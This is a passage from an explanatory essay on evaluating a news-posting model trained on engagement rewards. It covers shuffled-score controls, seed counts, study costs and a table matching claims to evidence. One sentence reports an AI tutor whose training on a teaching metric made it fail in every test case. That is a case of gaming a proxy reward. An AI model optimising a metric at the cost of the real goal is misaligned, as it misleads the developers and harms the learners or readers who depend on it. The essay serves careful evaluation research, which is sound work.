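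Shuffled controls have already changed conclusions. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), researchers gave an agent extra training on target texts, and its score rose from 49.5% to 69.3%. Shuffled targets gave 76.0% and random words in the same format gave 73.4%, so the content of the targets apparently didn't matter. Without a control, the researchers might have concluded that it had helped.

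In other cases, the control shows that the real reward does matter. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) compares two rewards for a model that looks for bugs in code. One was given only when a program confirmed the model's counterexample. The other was given at random, at a rate equal to the model's initial success rate, so the model received both equally often at the start. The model's counterexamples became valid more often with the first reward but not with the second.

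For Walter, the way the developer shuffles the scores also matters. Shuffling them across the whole collection removes information about which topics are popular as well as which writing is popular. If the developer shuffles scores only among posts about the same article, the information about topics remains, so any advantage the real scores still have must come from how people wrote about those topics.

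The last column below gives an invented result, in extra good posts per hundred:

| Engagement-trained model compared with | What its lead measures | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, original prompt | Everything that training changed | +15 |
| Untrained model, better prompt | What training adds to clear instructions | +3 |
| Model fine-tuned on the same popular posts | What generating and scoring posts adds to imitation | +2 |
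| Same training with shuffled scores | What the engagement scores add | +1 |

A developer who ran only the first comparison would report a gain of 15 posts per hundred from training on engagement, but only one of those 15 would be due to the engagement scores.

### The missing study

The study needs about 600 articles to have a good chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy. Krishnan and Evans should use articles published after both the original model's training and their own. *Checking the Checkers* warns that tests older than the model can make any reward look useful.

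Every trained condition also needs at least three seeds. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) uses three seeds to compare three rewards for a model only slightly larger than Walter's. One reward came last with every seed, which is fairly convincing, but the order of the other two depended on the seed.

A single training run can be enough evidence of a large effect. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), training on a teaching metric made an AI tutor fail in every test case, which is unlikely to be luck. A difference of a few points needs more than one run because it could be due to chance, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos found when they changed only the seed.

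Fact-checkers and readers then judge accuracy and clarity blind, as for the Bluesky claim. The study covers the five models in the comparisons above. If each training run writes posts on a third of the articles, the five models produce 3,000 posts. Fact-checking them at three minutes per post would take 150 hours, while the nine training runs would take about three hours at Walter's speed. Rating therefore takes up almost all of the time, which helps explain why small teams put it off. Testing only the engagement-trained model, the shuffled control and the better prompt would cut the fact-checking to 90 hours.

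The last step would be a live test, with surveys and fact-checks, that randomly assigns subscribers to feeds written by those three models. Krishnan and Evans's guide includes a simpler live test in which both models post about every article and software records the engagement. That test has no survey or fact-check, and if the same followers see both posts, whichever appears first may get most of the reactions.

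### Matching the claim to the evidence

A developer who can't run the full study can make a smaller claim, but even the weakest claim in the table below needs more evidence than Krishnan and Evans provide. They never show that training raised Walter's reward. In the first run, the average reward barely differed between the two groups they print. For the 200-step run, they say only that rewards ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 and then became more uniform. They treat the uniformity as a sign of learning, although rewards also became more uniform just before the first run collapsed.

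| Claim | Least evidence that makes it credible | Evidence for Walter |
|---|---|---|
| Training raised the reward | Higher average reward than the untrained model on held-out articles, with several seeds | Ranges and a few examples from training |
| Users engage more | A live test that randomly assigns users to models | None |
| Readers prefer the output | Blind comparisons by many readers on several hundred held-out articles, against a well-prompted untrained model | None |
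| Quality rose on stated criteria | Criteria fixed in advance, and blind ratings or fact-checks for each one on held-out articles; several seeds if the claim is about the method | Unblinded or unexplained scores on six prompts, none for accuracy |
| Engagement is a valid reward for quality | All the evidence for the previous claim, plus a clear lead over training with shuffled scores, and quality that keeps rising up to the training strength in use | None |
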